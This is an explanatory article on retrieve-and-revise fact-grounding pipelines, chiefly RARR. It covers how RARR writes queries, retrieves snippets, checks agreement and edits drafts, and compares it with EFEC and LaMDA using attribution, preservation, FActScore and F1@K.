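# Retrieve-and-revise pipelines for factual grounding: how RARR works, what it gains and what it costs

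## What does it mean to ground an answer in evidence?

A retrieve-and-revise pipeline takes an answer a language model has already written (the draft), searches for evidence on the statements in it, and edits the draft to fit that evidence. The best-known design is RARR, short for Retrofit Attribution using Research and Revision, which Gao, Dai and colleagues (2022) proposed as an add-on for any text generator. The pipeline does not change the underlying model. People build such systems because language models hallucinate, meaning they produce fluent statements that are false, and readers who see only the finished text have little to help them identify those statements.

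### Why fluent text can be false

A language model learns by predicting the next word in a very large body of text. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, proved that this training leads to false statements even if every sentence in the training text is true. Their proof turns writing into a sorting problem. Take a pile of statements, half of them true ones from the training text and half random errors, and sort them by the probability that the model assigns to each. Some will land on the wrong side. The share of errors in what the model writes is then at least about twice the share that the sorting gets wrong. ("About" covers two correction terms, both small when false statements far outnumber true ones and the model's probabilities match the training text.)

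Sorting works well where there is a pattern to learn, as in spelling or grammar, but birthdays follow no pattern. For each person, one date is right and 364 are wrong, and nothing else in the text indicates which is right. In a simplified setting, Kalai and colleagues derived a rule of thumb that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a model that has had only this training should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Country capitals appear often, and models rarely get them wrong.

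Later stages of training lower the error rate, but the usual tests reward guessing. Most give a point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess can't lower a model's score. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini was slightly more accurate than GPT-5-mini, so a developer choosing between them by accuracy would pick o4-mini. But o4-mini had an error rate of over three quarters, while GPT-5-mini often declined to answer and made many fewer errors.

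Newer models recall more, yet the gap has not closed. The testing firm behind Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* puts the best accuracy on AA-Omniscience, its test of knowledge and hallucination, at 67%, for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. (The remaining third includes refusals as well as errors.)

This matters more because models often state guesses as if they were facts. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) asked five models with downloadable weights 142 factual questions, each once in full and once with its main subject removed. Raters marked every answer for correctness and for hedging words such as "I think" or "might". Of the wrong answers, 75.3% contained no hedge. Hedged answers were wrong more often than unhedged ones (64.0% versus 40.2%), but the difference is far too small to tell a reader which statements to look up. The models were instructed to answer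 concisely, which may have removed some hedges. Even so, a system for finding false statements in a draft has to judge them by something other than their tone.

### Claims, snippets and support

The system compares claims in a draft with evidence snippets, which are short passages from retrieved pages. A claim is one checkable statement, which many papers call an atomic fact. A sentence often contains several claims. For example, Gao and colleagues used a draft about a television comedy as a test input, and it included the sentence "It premiered on 24 February 2014 on BBC One". This sentence makes one claim about the date and another about the channel, and either could be wrong without the other.

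A claim has attribution when an identified source supports it. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) gives a precise test: a statement *s* is attributable to a passage *P* if an ordinary listener would agree that "According to *P*, *s*". In one example, a chatbot discussing George Harrison's first solo album replies that "he was 25 years old". The reply can't be judged without its context, so the judge first expands it into a full statement, that George Harrison was 25 years old when *Wonderwall Music* came out. A Wikipedia paragraph supports this statement because it dates his birth to February 1943 and the album to November 1968, from which a reader can work out his age. Automatic systems also have trouble with the expansion step, because a claim taken out of a draft tends to lose the noun its pronoun referred to.

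Human judges are slow, so most systems use an entailment model, which estimates whether one text supports another, contradicts it or leaves it undecided. The undecided category includes some apparent contradictions. For example, "Shakira is a Colombian singer" doesn't refute "Shakira is Canadian", because people can hold two citizenships, and the guidelines for FEVER, a widely used dataset, told annotators to mark such a claim as undecided. When *TRUE* (2022), a study of ways to test whether a text is consistent with its source, scored such data, it counted supported claims as consistent and both refuted and undecided claims as inconsistent. RARR's automatic attribution score uses the entailment model from that study. For each sentence of the answer, it takes the highest probability that any snippet supports the sentence, then averages these probabilities over all sentences. A low score can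 therefore mean either that the evidence contradicts the answer or that the search found nothing relevant.

Factuality is agreement with the world, which in practice means agreement with a reference source, such as Wikipedia, that a judge treats as correct. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) uses the word more loosely, for agreement with a document the user supplies as well as agreement with general world knowledge. An answer can agree with one but not the other often enough that it is useful to keep the narrower meaning. Grounding is tying an answer to evidence outside the model so that its statements can be attributed to it.

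### Faithful to the document and still wrong

Suppose a document from a few years ago names a minister who has since been replaced, and a user asks who the minister is now. Huang (2026), in *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models*, uses a similar case to distinguish attribution from truth. An answer that copies the name from the document is perfectly attributed but false. The new minister's name would be the true answer, but the document doesn't support it. If the user had asked who held the office according to the document, the copied name would have been both attributed and true.

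If a model's draft gives the current name of something and the search returns a document with the old name, a pipeline that edits answers to fit evidence will replace a true statement with a false one and attach a source to it, even when the editor works as designed. Gao and colleagues avoided calling their system a fact-checker because "attribution does not entail correctness". Rashkin and colleagues likewise left source quality to separate measures. A rise in attribution is therefore a rise in factuality only to the extent that the sources are correct and up to date, and an experiment has to measure factuality separately to show that it rose.

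### Before writing, after writing, or from memory

A system can search for evidence before or after the model writes an answer, or it can skip the search and have the model check its own work. These options differ in the information each brings to the answer.

The most common approach is to retrieve evidence before writing, usually called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. The system searches on the user's question, puts the passages it finds into the model's input, and asks for an answer based on them. In a survey of 134 papers on text generation with sources, Schreieder, Schopf and Färber (2025), in *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation*, found that 58% of the approaches that use outside evidence retrieve first, while 18% retrieve afterwards. In most of the rest, the user supplies the evidence; 4% search during writing. The survey's literature search dates from February 2025. In RAG,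 the question determines what evidence the model gets, and the evidence arrives early enough to shape the whole answer. The model can still depart from it, however. Gao and colleagues cite earlier studies in which models given retrieved documents added material from elsewhere, ignored the documents, or contradicted them.

A system that searches after writing a draft can look for evidence on the claims in that draft, including ones nobody could have anticipated before the model made them. Suppose a user asks who heads an institution, and the draft gives a name and a date of appointment. If the system searches using only the question, it will look for the name. If it searches using the draft, it can also check the date, which the user never asked about and the model may have invented.

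A false claim can be a poor search query because, unlike most questions, it may lack the words needed to find the relevant evidence. *FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018) gives the example "Fiji's largest island is Kauai." The sentence "Kauai is the oldest Hawaiian Island" refutes this claim, but the claim does not mention Hawaii.

In self-checking, also called an internal consistency method, the model rereads its draft or answers the same question several times, and the system looks for disagreement. This can be worth doing, because a model may have the right fact available and still write the wrong one, and a second pass can catch a contradiction or a missing step. But self-checking brings in no new facts about the world, so it cannot supply one the model lacks. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday,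 telling it to reply only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. The disagreement shows that the model was guessing, and a system could use it to withhold the answer, but the true date is in autumn and cannot be found by comparing the three replies. Agreement doesn't show that an answer is correct either. Huang writes that agreement among samples from one model supplies "no independent witness", and a model can repeat a popular misconception every time.

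Self-checking should therefore help most with careless errors, and retrieval should help most with gaps in knowledge. How many real errors are of each kind has to be measured.

### Where revising after writing came from

Checking text against retrieved evidence is older than chatbots, and the text was at first written by people. FEVER, the dataset with the Fiji and Shakira examples, consists of 185,445 claims that annotators wrote by taking facts from Wikipedia and often altering them. Other annotators then labelled each claim as supported, refuted or lacking enough information, and recorded the sentences that supported or refuted it. Earlier work on entailment gave the system the relevant passage, but FEVER required the system to find it. Thorne and colleagues built a pipeline that retrieves documents, selects sentences from them and passes these to an entailment model. Selecting the sentences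 was the hardest step. The pipeline labelled 50.91% of claims correctly, but only 31.87% when it also had to produce the right evidence.

Labeling a claim as false does not correct it. In *Evidence-based Factual Error Correction*, Thorne and Vlachos (2021) built a system to correct false claims, which later papers call EFEC. There were plenty of claims with labels and evidence, but very few false claims paired with their corrections. So they hid some of the words in a claim and trained an editor to restore them, given evidence from Wikipedia. An editor trained this way should draw the missing words from the evidence, so if the wrong word in a false claim is hidden, it should fill in the right one.

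Whether the editor can correct a claim depends heavily on which words the system masks. In one case, a claim gave the wrong release year, 1994, for the film *Ghost*. The system masked nearly everything except the year, so the editor could not fix the error even though the evidence contained the correct date. Thorne and Vlachos also recognized that a good correction needs more than support from evidence. "France is in South America" could become "France is a republic", which any encyclopedia supports, but a reader would want "France is in Europe". Later work calls this concern preservation, meaning how much of a draft's intent and wording survives the revision.

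An early experiment compared correcting claims from evidence with correcting them from memory. A language model that filled gaps in the claims using what it had learned in training satisfactorily corrected 15% of them, compared with 40% for the best of the editors trained to restore hidden words using retrieved evidence. The language model had not been trained for the task, so evidence does not account for the whole difference.

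Google applied the loop to conversation a year later. Its dialogue model LaMDA (*LaMDA*, 2022) first writes a base reply that the user does not see. The same model, further trained for a research step, then sends queries to a set of tools (a search system, a calculator and a translator), reads the results, and either sends another query or writes the final reply. To train the model for this step, Google collected 40,000 turns of dialogue in which crowdworkers had looked up claims and rewritten statements to match what they found. In the simplest example, the base reply gives Rafael Nadal's age as 31, the search system returns 35, and the model changes the number.

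In a longer example, a user asked for an opinion of the sculptor Rosalie Gascoigne's work, and the model's draft reply said that she had inspired Miró. This is almost certainly false, because Miró was active from 1918 to the late 1960s and Gascoigne held her first solo exhibitions in the early 1970s. The user had not mentioned Miró, so a search based on the user's question would not have targeted this claim. The research step searched for both names, found nothing to support the link, and produced a new reply. That reply cited a web address for the statement that Gascoigne had practised Japanese flower arrangement before she turned to sculpture. It left out the false claim, but it also left out the draft's remark that her later work was better than her earlier work, which nobody had shown to be wrong.

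EFEC had to be trained on claims from the existing FEVER dataset, and LaMDA on dialogues that Google collected for the purpose. LaMDA's research step was also tied to a single model. RARR kept the retrieve-and-revise loop but replaced the special training with a few worked examples in a prompt, which let it take drafts from any model. Checking each draft still requires searches and extra model calls that a plain answer doesn't need.

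A buyer can't always tell from published leaderboards whether grounding answers in outside evidence is worth paying for. On the FACTS suite, which Cheng and colleagues released in December 2025, Claude 4.5 Opus scored 30.6% on questions it had to answer from memory and 73.2% on questions it could answer with a search tool. But the two sets contained different questions, and the memory set had been filtered to keep those that other models found hard, so the 43-point gap doesn't measure how much search helped. To measure how much evidence improves factuality and what it costs, one has to check the same questions or drafts with and without evidence, and count the searches and model calls.

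## How does RARR research and revise a draft?

RARR takes a draft and returns a revised text with an attribution report, a list of at most five evidence snippets meant to support that text. Gao and colleagues built most of the system from one language model, Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM, which writes the search queries, judges whether a snippet conflicts with the draft, and makes the edits. Each request to PaLM begins with worked examples that the researchers wrote by hand (six for queries, eight for judging conflicts, seven for editing), and PaLM continues the pattern for the new draft without special training. They wrote these prompts by checking the results on about a dozen passages.

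The whole procedure fits in a few lines:

```
queries = empty set
repeat 3 times:
    add write_queries(draft) to queries

evidence = empty list
for each query q:
    pages = first 5 search results for q
    snippets = four-sentence windows of the pages
    add (q, the snippet most relevant to q) to evidence

text = draft
for each (q, e) in evidence:
    if text and e disagree about q:
        new = edit(text, q, e)
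        if new differs from text by at most 50 characters
           and by at most half the draft's length:
            text = new

report = the 5 or fewer snippets that best cover the queries
return text, report
```

One of their examples, a draft about India's 7th Central Pay Commission, illustrates these steps. The commission reviewed the pay of central government employees. According to the draft, Justice Ashok Kumar Mathur headed the commission, which was created in 2014 and reported in 2016. The last date is wrong, because the commission reported on 19 November 2015. Gao and colleagues published the draft, one snippet and the revised text, but not the steps in between, so the queries and model replies below are illustrations in the format of their prompts.

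### Finding the evidence

The prompt for writing queries contains short passages, each followed by questions a person might google to verify it. One passage places the Stanford Prison Experiment in the basement of Encina Hall and is followed by a question about where the experiment took place. A longer passage, about how airflow alternates between the nostrils, has four questions. For the pay-commission draft, the model might write questions about who headed the commission, when the government set it up, and when it submitted its report.

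PaLM generates text partly at random, so two runs on the same draft produce different questions, and a single run can miss a claim. RARR therefore generates questions three times and pools the results. When the researchers read the questions for 40 drafts, they found that the questions covered every aspect of the text in more than 80% of the drafts. For drafts from a conversation, the prompt also includes the earlier turns, so that the model can use a name in the question where the draft has only "he" or "it".

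RARR then sends each query to Google Search and takes the first five web pages. It slides a four-sentence window down each page, breaking at headings, and treats each window as a candidate snippet. A much smaller model, trained on a public collection of search queries and passages, scores the candidates for relevance to the query, and RARR keeps only the highest-scoring one. A draft with ten queries therefore yields ten snippets, chosen from candidates on up to fifty pages.

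For the query about the reporting date, the published snippet gives 19 November 2015 as the day the commission submitted its report. SCC Online's *Seventh Pay Commission submitted its report to the Central Government* covers the same event, but its opening lines give the submission date as 19 November, without a year. The only year nearby is in 1 January 2016, the date the commission recommended for putting its proposals into effect, which may also be the source of the draft's wrong year. If RARR had retrieved a four-sentence window from that page, the text would have been highly relevant to the query, but a model could easily have taken it as confirming the draft's error.

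Retrieval worked best when a draft was about something with a distinctive name, such as a film, a major event or a person. It worked less well for general statements. A search on whether video games require electricity tends to find pages on related topics, because few people write down something so obvious. Common names also caused problems in a test on news summaries. A query about where John Doe lived could return pages about another John Doe, because the query left out the story's other details.

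### Checking and editing the text

RARR works through the snippets one at a time. The agreement model, which is PaLM with the second of the three prompts, receives the current text, a query and the snippet for that query. It decides whether the text and the snippet imply the same answer to the query, writing out both answers before giving a verdict (chain-of-thought prompting). Here it might write that the commission submitted its report in 2015, not 2016, and then that this disagrees with the draft. Both the draft and the snippet contain two dates, but the query limits the comparison to the reporting date.

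If the answers agree, the text stays as it is. If they disagree, PaLM receives the same three inputs with the editing prompt. It first identifies the part of the text that is wrong, here the year 2016, and then writes out the whole passage, changing only 2016 to 2015. According to Gao and colleagues, identifying the wrong part first helps the model stay close to the existing text.

The model sometimes rewrites far too much, producing a text that resembles the snippet more than the draft. RARR therefore rejects any edit that changes more than 50 characters or more than half the length of the original text. It measures changes by edit distance, the number of single characters that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn one text into the other. The pay-commission correction has an edit distance of one in a draft of 131 characters, so it is within both limits.

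Some drafts rest on a false premise and need a complete rewrite, which RARR will reject because of this limit. The limit may also have been looser in practice than described. In one revision that the researchers present as a success, RARR replaces the credited writer of the song "It's My Party" with four other names and trims the description of its singer. Those changes total more than 50 characters, so either the edit got past the limit or the example combines several edits.

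RARR applies its limit on edit size to each edit separately. Each edit starts from the text produced by the previous one, so the order of the snippets can matter. If two sources give different dates, the second can overwrite a correction based on the first, and RARR has no step for deciding which source to trust. EFEC, an earlier system trained on FEVER claims, instead gives its editor several snippets at once.

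PaLM bases its judgements on the worked examples, and a few of them are odd. In one, the passage credits Michael Lloyd with producing the song "Time of My Life" and the snippet mentions only a remix by him, yet the pair is labelled as agreeing. In another, the passage traces social work to the 1800s and the snippet traces it to the 1880s. That pair is labelled as conflicting, although the 1880s fall within the 1800s.

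None of the eight examples has a snippet that clearly leaves the question unanswered. Unlike an entailment model, the agreement model has only two verdicts, so a snippet that doesn't answer the question must count as either agreement or conflict. If it counts as agreement, the claim stays in the text without support. Gao and colleagues list as a limitation that RARR tends to keep claims it can't attribute, including some hallucinations it should delete.

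An editing example has a more serious flaw. The passage says that Phoenix Mills, an Indian company, was founded in 1854 and has a history of over 160 years. The snippet gives the founding year as 1905. The model answer corrects the year but keeps the 160 years, which can't be right for a company founded in 1905. An editor that follows this pattern will correct a fact but leave the claims that depend on it unchanged, and RARR did make mistakes of this kind when it revised chains of reasoning.

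### Choosing the snippets for the report

After the last edit, RARR selects the snippets that the reader will see. The researchers set the maximum at five after inspecting 30 examples and finding that five were enough to support a full passage. To choose among the snippets, RARR uses the relevance scores again. If *S*(*q*, *e*) is the relevance of snippet *e* to query *q*, the coverage of a set of snippets *A* is

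coverage(*A*) = Σ over all queries *q* of [ the highest *S*(*q*, *e*) among the snippets *e* in *A* ]

RARR computes this total for every possible set of up to five snippets and keeps the set that scores highest. Twelve snippets give 792 sets of five, which are quick to score because the calculation needs no further calls to PaLM. The formula favours variety. Pooling three runs often produces several versions of one question, such as "When did the commission report?" and "What year did the commission submit its report?". A single good snippet scores highly on both, so adding a second snippet about the same date raises the total very little. A snippet about who headed the commission would raise it more.

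Coverage depends on the queries and the snippets but not on the revised text, so the report can include a snippet that is on topic but doesn't support the revision. A snippet can even contradict the revised text if RARR found the conflict but rejected the edit as too large. Gao and colleagues recommend showing readers which parts of a revision lack support, so that they don't assume every sentence has a source just because there is a report.

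RARR raised the pay-commission draft's attribution score from 50% to 100% and also scored 100% for preservation. The researchers gave the original draft 50% because the evidence supported its first sentence but not all of its second. EFEC reduced the same draft to one sentence, which said only that the commission dated from 2014. That sentence was fully attributed, but it omitted the commission's head and the date of its report, and it scored zero for preservation. LaMDA's research step produced a chatty remark about minimum salaries and scored zero on both measures.

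### Removing one part at a time

Gao and colleagues ran altered versions of RARR on three kinds of drafts to find out how much each part matters. PaLM wrote answers to factual questions and chains of reasoning that lead to a yes-or-no answer, while LaMDA wrote replies in conversations. Attribution here is the automatic score from the entailment model. Preservation is 100 minus the edit distance as a percentage of the draft's length, so a score of 90 means the edit distance was a tenth of the draft's length. Arrows run from the score before editing to the score after.

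| Version | Factual answers: attribution | Preservation | Reasoning: attribution | Preservation | Conversation: attribution | Preservation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full RARR | 45.6 → 54.9 | 89.6 | 37.6 → 45.1 | 89.9 | 18.8 → 29.4 | 80.2 |
| No agreement model | 45.6 → 50.6 | 82.6 | 37.8 → 46.9 | 83.4 | 18.8 → 28.8 | 72.0 |
| Whole draft as the query | 45.4 → 47.2 | 98.4 | 39.4 → 30.3 | 98.8 | 19.7 → 20.6 | 96.3 |
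| Each sentence as a query | 49.1 → 52.1 | 97.0 | 43.7 → 44.3 | 98.8 | 19.0 → 19.6 | 97.0 |

These scores come from single runs. Across three runs of the full system on the factual answers, the standard deviation was 1.2 points for attribution and 0.5 for preservation, so differences of about a point mean little.

Without the agreement model, PaLM edits the text for every snippet, whether or not the two conflict. Preservation fell by 6.5 to 8.2 points. The extra edits did not reliably improve attribution, which was 4.3 points lower on factual answers, 1.8 points higher on reasoning and about the same in conversation. The editing prompt helps explain why. It ends with "This suggests", and in all seven examples the next words identify a mistake, so a model that continues the pattern will report a mistake even where there is none.

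Without the agreement model, RARR's editor can change a claim based on evidence that doesn't address it. One draft said that ocean currents had brought the crown-of-thorns starfish to the Great Barrier Reef. The retrieved snippet said only that ballast water, which ships carry for stability, is a major route by which marine species reach new places. It didn't mention the starfish or the reef, but the editor still replaced "ocean currents" with "ballast water". The full system edits less freely, and left unchanged 90% of the factual answers that the evidence already supported almost completely.

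The other two alterations concern the queries. One uses the whole draft as a single search query, which is simpler than writing questions with three model calls per draft. It worked badly, even though the researchers kept three snippets for the query instead of one. The snippets tended to miss the parts of the draft that needed checking, and attribution rose by less than two points on factual answers and by about one in conversation. On reasoning, attribution fell by nine points, which is hard to explain because the edits changed only about 1% of the text.

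Searching with each sentence of the draft works about as well as writing questions for factual answers and reasoning, but much worse for conversation. Gao and colleagues combine attribution and preservation into a single score, their harmonic mean, which is low if either one is low. Sentence queries scored 67.8 on factual answers, against 68.1 for the full system, and 61.2 on reasoning, against 60.0. In conversation they scored 32.6, against 43.1, probably because conversational replies are full of pronouns, and a sentence about "him" makes a poor query.

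Each version measures the draft against the snippets it found itself, and the snippets found with sentence queries supported the unedited draft better than those found with questions (43.7 against 37.6 on reasoning). Editing then raised attribution on reasoning by only 0.6 points with sentence queries, compared with 7.5 with questions. Much of the combined score for sentence queries comes from high preservation, which is what a system gets when it hardly corrects anything.

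In one example the researchers give, a draft stated that Georgia is called the Peach State but that California actually produces the most peaches. Searching on the sentence turned up an article that repeated the claim about California. RARR searched on the question "Which state produces the most peaches?", which didn't presuppose an answer, and found a newer article reporting that South Carolina had overtaken California. RARR changed the text to match, but the edit lowered its preservation score and therefore its combined score.

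The example shows well how a query can seek confirmation, but the edit may not have improved the draft. California has long grown far more peaches than any other state, so the newer article may have been wrong, and RARR may have replaced a true statement with a false one. A neutral question keeps the draft's wording from biasing the search, but it doesn't make the top result reliable.

Another weakness of sentence queries is that they work best when the web contains sentences like those in the draft. PaLM's factual answers often read like Wikipedia, so the researchers repeated the test with Wikipedia excluded from the search results. On factual answers, the combined score fell by 7.5 points with sentence queries (to 60.3) and by 3.8 with questions (to 64.3). On reasoning, it fell by 4.5 and 2.4 points respectively, which left the two versions within a point of each other. This is a practical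 reason to write questions when a company wants to check drafts against its own documents, which may be nothing like an encyclopedia.

### Changing the models and the search engine

RARR's results depended much more on the language model than on the search engine. Replacing Google Search with Microsoft's Bing changed the results by less than 1%. Replacing PaLM with its smaller, 62-billion-parameter version throughout cut the gain in attribution on factual answers from 9.3 points to 4.0, and the gain on reasoning from 7.5 to 1.3.

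The researchers also tried having the small model write the queries and the large one do the editing. This lost almost nothing on factual answers and in conversation, and they concluded that size matters more for the editor. Their results for reasoning fit that conclusion less well. The gain fell from 7.5 points to 3.5 when only the query writer was smaller, so most of the loss came from the queries. A plausible explanation is that what needs checking is harder to identify in a chain of reasoning than in a plain statement about a film or a song.

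OpenAI's text-davinci-003, a model in the GPT-3 family, did slightly better than PaLM with nearly the same prompts. All of these models are several generations old, so the exact differences may not hold for current ones. *RARR Unraveled* (Ross, Khramtsova and colleagues, 2025) re-examines each component of the system, covering both how it detects hallucinations and how it corrects them.

The public code from CMU, Google Research, and UC Irvine uses text-davinci-003 and Bing. People who want to try the program without paying for a search API can use a setting that has a language model write the evidence instead of retrieving it. According to the instructions, users should never turn this on when they want to improve attribution, because the invented evidence may contain hallucinations. The later steps run as before and still produce a revised text and a report with evidence snippets, but the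 snippets don't come from any source.

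## How much did RARR improve the drafts it was tested on?

In their main test, from 2022, Gao and colleagues ran RARR on 150 drafts for each of three tasks. Human raters found that revision raised the share of sentences fully supported by the evidence from 35.4% to 43.4% in factual answers, from 24.5% to 31.5% in chains of reasoning, and from 13.2% to 28.3% in conversational replies. RARR kept the draft's intent in at least 90% of cases. More than half of the sentences in every task still lacked full support after revision. The percentages are mainly of historical interest because the drafts came from older models, PaLM and LaMDA, but researchers still compare new pipelines with RARR and use some of its measures.

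### How the raters scored a revision

To measure attribution, a rater read each sentence next to the snippets in the attribution report and marked it as attributable only if at least one snippet supported everything in it. In one example from the instructions, a passage says that the South Carolina Gamecocks won the 2017 women's college basketball tournament. A snippet says that the team beat Mississippi State 67–55 for its first national championship but doesn't give the year, so the sentence fails even though it is true. But a sentence that one snippet fully supported passed even if another snippet contradicted it. A text's attribution score is the percentage of its sentences that pass.

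Three raters judged each example in a pilot, but each later example had only one rater, so the main results include no check on whether raters agreed.

During development the researchers used the automatic score, in which an entailment model replaces the human raters. It correlated with the human score at 0.74, but the model tended to classify sentences as supported when raters did not. Revised factual answers scored 54.9 on the automatic measure and 43.4 with raters. The two measures differed less on the gain from revision (9.3 points automatic, 8.0 human), so the automatic score is better for comparing versions of a system than for estimating how much of a text is supported.

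To measure preservation, a rater compares the revision with the draft and scores it 1 if it fully keeps the intent and 0 if it doesn't. The researchers then multiply this score by the automatic preservation score, which is based on edit distance, so a revision that changes the intent scores zero however few letters it changes. Raters ignore differences in the facts themselves, since otherwise every correction would count as a loss. In the instructions, for example, two passages about how Britain pays for its health service have the same intent, although one puts the budget at £176.5 billion and the other at £118 billion.

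As in the automatic tests, the overall score is the harmonic mean of the two:

harmonic mean = 2 × attribution × preservation / (attribution + preservation)

On factual answers, RARR scored 43.4 for attribution and 83.1 for preservation, a harmonic mean of 57.0. EFEC, the earlier editor trained on FEVER claims, scored 48.3 and 10.4, a harmonic mean of 17.1. An ordinary average would have given EFEC 29.4. The stricter harmonic mean makes sense because an editor could reach 100% attribution by replacing the draft with a retrieved page.

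### RARR, EFEC and LaMDA on the same drafts

The table gives the human scores for all three systems, with attribution before and after editing.

| Drafts | System | Attribution | Intent kept | Preservation | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual answers | RARR | 35.4 → 43.4 | 90.0% | 83.1 | 57.0 |
| | EFEC | 35.4 → 48.3 | 16.0% | 10.4 | 17.1 |
| | LaMDA | 18.3 → 30.4 | 26.0% | 21.1 | 24.9 |
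| Reasoning | RARR | 24.5 → 31.5 | 92.6% | 84.6 | 45.9 |
| | EFEC | 24.5 → 51.7 | 6.0% | 3.8 | 7.1 |
| | LaMDA | 15.8 → 27.0 | 40.0% | 33.7 | 30.0 |
| Conversation | RARR | 13.2 → 28.3 | 95.6% | 78.1 | 41.5 |
| | EFEC | 13.2 → 48.7 | 39.7% | 23.7 | 31.9 |
| | LaMDA | 16.0 → 27.1 | 21.3% | 12.0 | 16.6 |

EFEC used the evidence that RARR had retrieved, so the comparison tests only how well each system edits. EFEC raised attribution more on every task, largely by shortening the text. If one sentence in a three-sentence draft has support, the draft scores 33%, and deleting the other two raises the score to 100%. EFEC was trained on single sentences and often returned just one. Huang concludes from this comparison that an evaluation of revision should report both how many claims gained support and how much of the supported content survived.

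Gao and colleagues caution against reading the table as a ranking. They expect EFEC would do much better with multi-sentence training data. LaMDA was built for dialogue in which the user speaks first, so for the other two tasks the researchers put an invented request, "Tell me something interesting", before the draft. LaMDA also retrieved its own evidence, which is why its scores before editing differ from the others. The researchers think the results mainly show that earlier systems were not designed for this task.

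A more demanding baseline is to leave the draft unchanged and attach RARR's snippets to it. Preservation is then 100 and attribution stays at its starting value, which gives harmonic means of 52.3 for factual answers, 39.4 for reasoning and 23.3 for conversation. RARR's edits added 4.7, 6.5 and 18.2 points respectively. Leaving the draft unchanged therefore accounts for most of RARR's 57.0 on factual answers, and it would have scored higher than EFEC on factual answers and reasoning.

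The gains were often smaller on other drafts. On GPT-3's drafts, RARR raised the automatic attribution score by 8.9 points for factual answers, but by only 3.7 for reasoning and 4.7 for conversational replies. The gains on explanations of exam questions were between 3.0 and 5.2 points. The score rose only from 18.5 to 18.9 on answers to questions from an online forum, which contain a lot of opinion, and it fell from 18.3 to 16.9 on news summaries.

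### Why so many sentences stayed without support

RARR cut the share of sentences in factual answers that lacked support from 64.6% to 56.6%, fixing a net one in eight of the unsupported sentences. The proportion was about one in eleven for reasoning and one in six for conversation.

To see how much better an editor could do, the researchers revised 30 factual answers by hand until they judged every sentence attributable. Their versions scored 88 for preservation, which gave a harmonic mean of 93.6. This is a rough ceiling, because the sample is small and the researchers judged their own edits, but it suggests that most drafts needed only light changes. RARR changed a similar share of the text in factual answers, about a tenth, but left more than half of the sentences without support. It made roughly enough changes, but often in the wrong places or without the right evidence.

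Gao and colleagues suspect that better retrieval would close a significant part of the gap, but they don't estimate how much. Measuring this would require giving the same editor hand-picked evidence and seeing how much more it fixed. Some sentences are unsupported for reasons other than a failed search. A reply such as "I agree" needs no source but still lowers the score, which affects conversation more than encyclopedic answers. Other sentences are true but have incomplete evidence, like the one about the Gamecocks.

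None of these scores measures whether the drafts became more accurate. In the closest test, PaLM read each text and extracted a short answer to the original question. Accuracy on factual questions rose by about 5% after RARR's revisions. This is evidence that the revisions improved factuality, but it covers only the claim that answers the question, and a draft usually makes several others.

On yes-or-no questions that require reasoning, revision by any of the three systems lowered accuracy slightly, by 2.6% at most. The researchers suspect this happened because some snippets were misleading and because RARR tends to correct a fact without revising the conclusions that depend on it. One question asked whether Homer Simpson needs two hands to count to five on his fingers. According to the draft, he has five fingers on each hand and so needs only one hand. RARR corrected the number to four but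 kept the conclusion, so the revised text had better attribution but still gave the wrong answer.

### Scoring claims instead of sentences

*FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) reports that RARR's test drafts averaged 18 to 29 words, while the biographies it studied averaged 110 to 155. In longer text, scoring whole sentences hides how many claims are wrong. ChatGPT's sentences contained 4.4 claims on average, and 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported claims. Under RARR's rule, a sentence with four correct claims and one error scores zero, and so does a sentence with five errors. Fixing one of two errors in a sentence therefore earns no credit.

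Min and colleagues therefore split each answer into claims and measure factual precision:

precision = supported claims / all claims

A model's FActScore is the share of claims in each answer that the source supports, averaged over all its answers, excluding refusals. The definition assumes that nobody could reasonably dispute whether the source supports a claim, that all claims matter equally, and that the source doesn't contradict itself. These assumptions hold fairly well for biographies checked against Wikipedia, but wouldn't for a contested scientific question. The early 2023 version of ChatGPT scored 58.3% on the biography test and declined to answer 14.2% of the requests.

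Human checking cost $4 per biography, so Min and colleagues also built automatic estimators, and they report an error of under 2%. This is the error in a model's average score, where wrong verdicts in opposite directions cancel out. It also depends on choosing the right estimator for each model. One version came within 0.4 points of the human score for ChatGPT but missed by 9.9 points for PerplexityAI, which has built-in search. An estimator can therefore rank models well but still be unreliable when a pipeline has to decide whether to edit a particular claim.

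Factual precision also doesn't measure omissions, so a pipeline can raise its precision by deleting whatever it can't verify. Min and colleagues give the example of an accurate biography of Mary I of England that ends with her being declared illegitimate, without explaining how she returned to the line of succession and became queen.

F1@K is a common remedy. It adds a measure of recall, meaning how much of the wanted information an answer contains. As *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* (2025) explains, nobody can usually list every claim that an ideal long answer should make, so the evaluator picks a number *K* of supported claims that counts as enough. Carnerero-Cano, Pronesti and colleagues (2026), in *FACTCORRECTOR*, set *K* to the median number of claims in an answer. If *S* is the number of supported claims, then

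recall at *K* = *S* / *K*, or 1 if *S* is larger than *K*

F1@*K* = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose an answer makes 20 claims, the source supports 16 of them, and *K* is 25. Precision is 16/20 = 0.80, recall is 16/25 = 0.64, and F1@25 is 2 × 0.80 × 0.64 / 1.44 = 0.71. The table shows how different revisions would change these scores.

| Revision | Supported claims | Precision | Recall | F1@25 |
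|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16 of 20 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| Delete the four unsupported claims | 16 of 16 | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.78 |
| Correct the four unsupported claims | 20 of 20 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| Keep only five safe claims | 5 of 5 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.33 |

Precision is perfect after all three revisions, but F1@25 is higher when a revision corrects errors than when it deletes them, and it drops when a revision removes most of the answer. Preservation serves a similar purpose in RARR's evaluation, but it is measured by comparing the revision with the draft instead of with a target number of facts.

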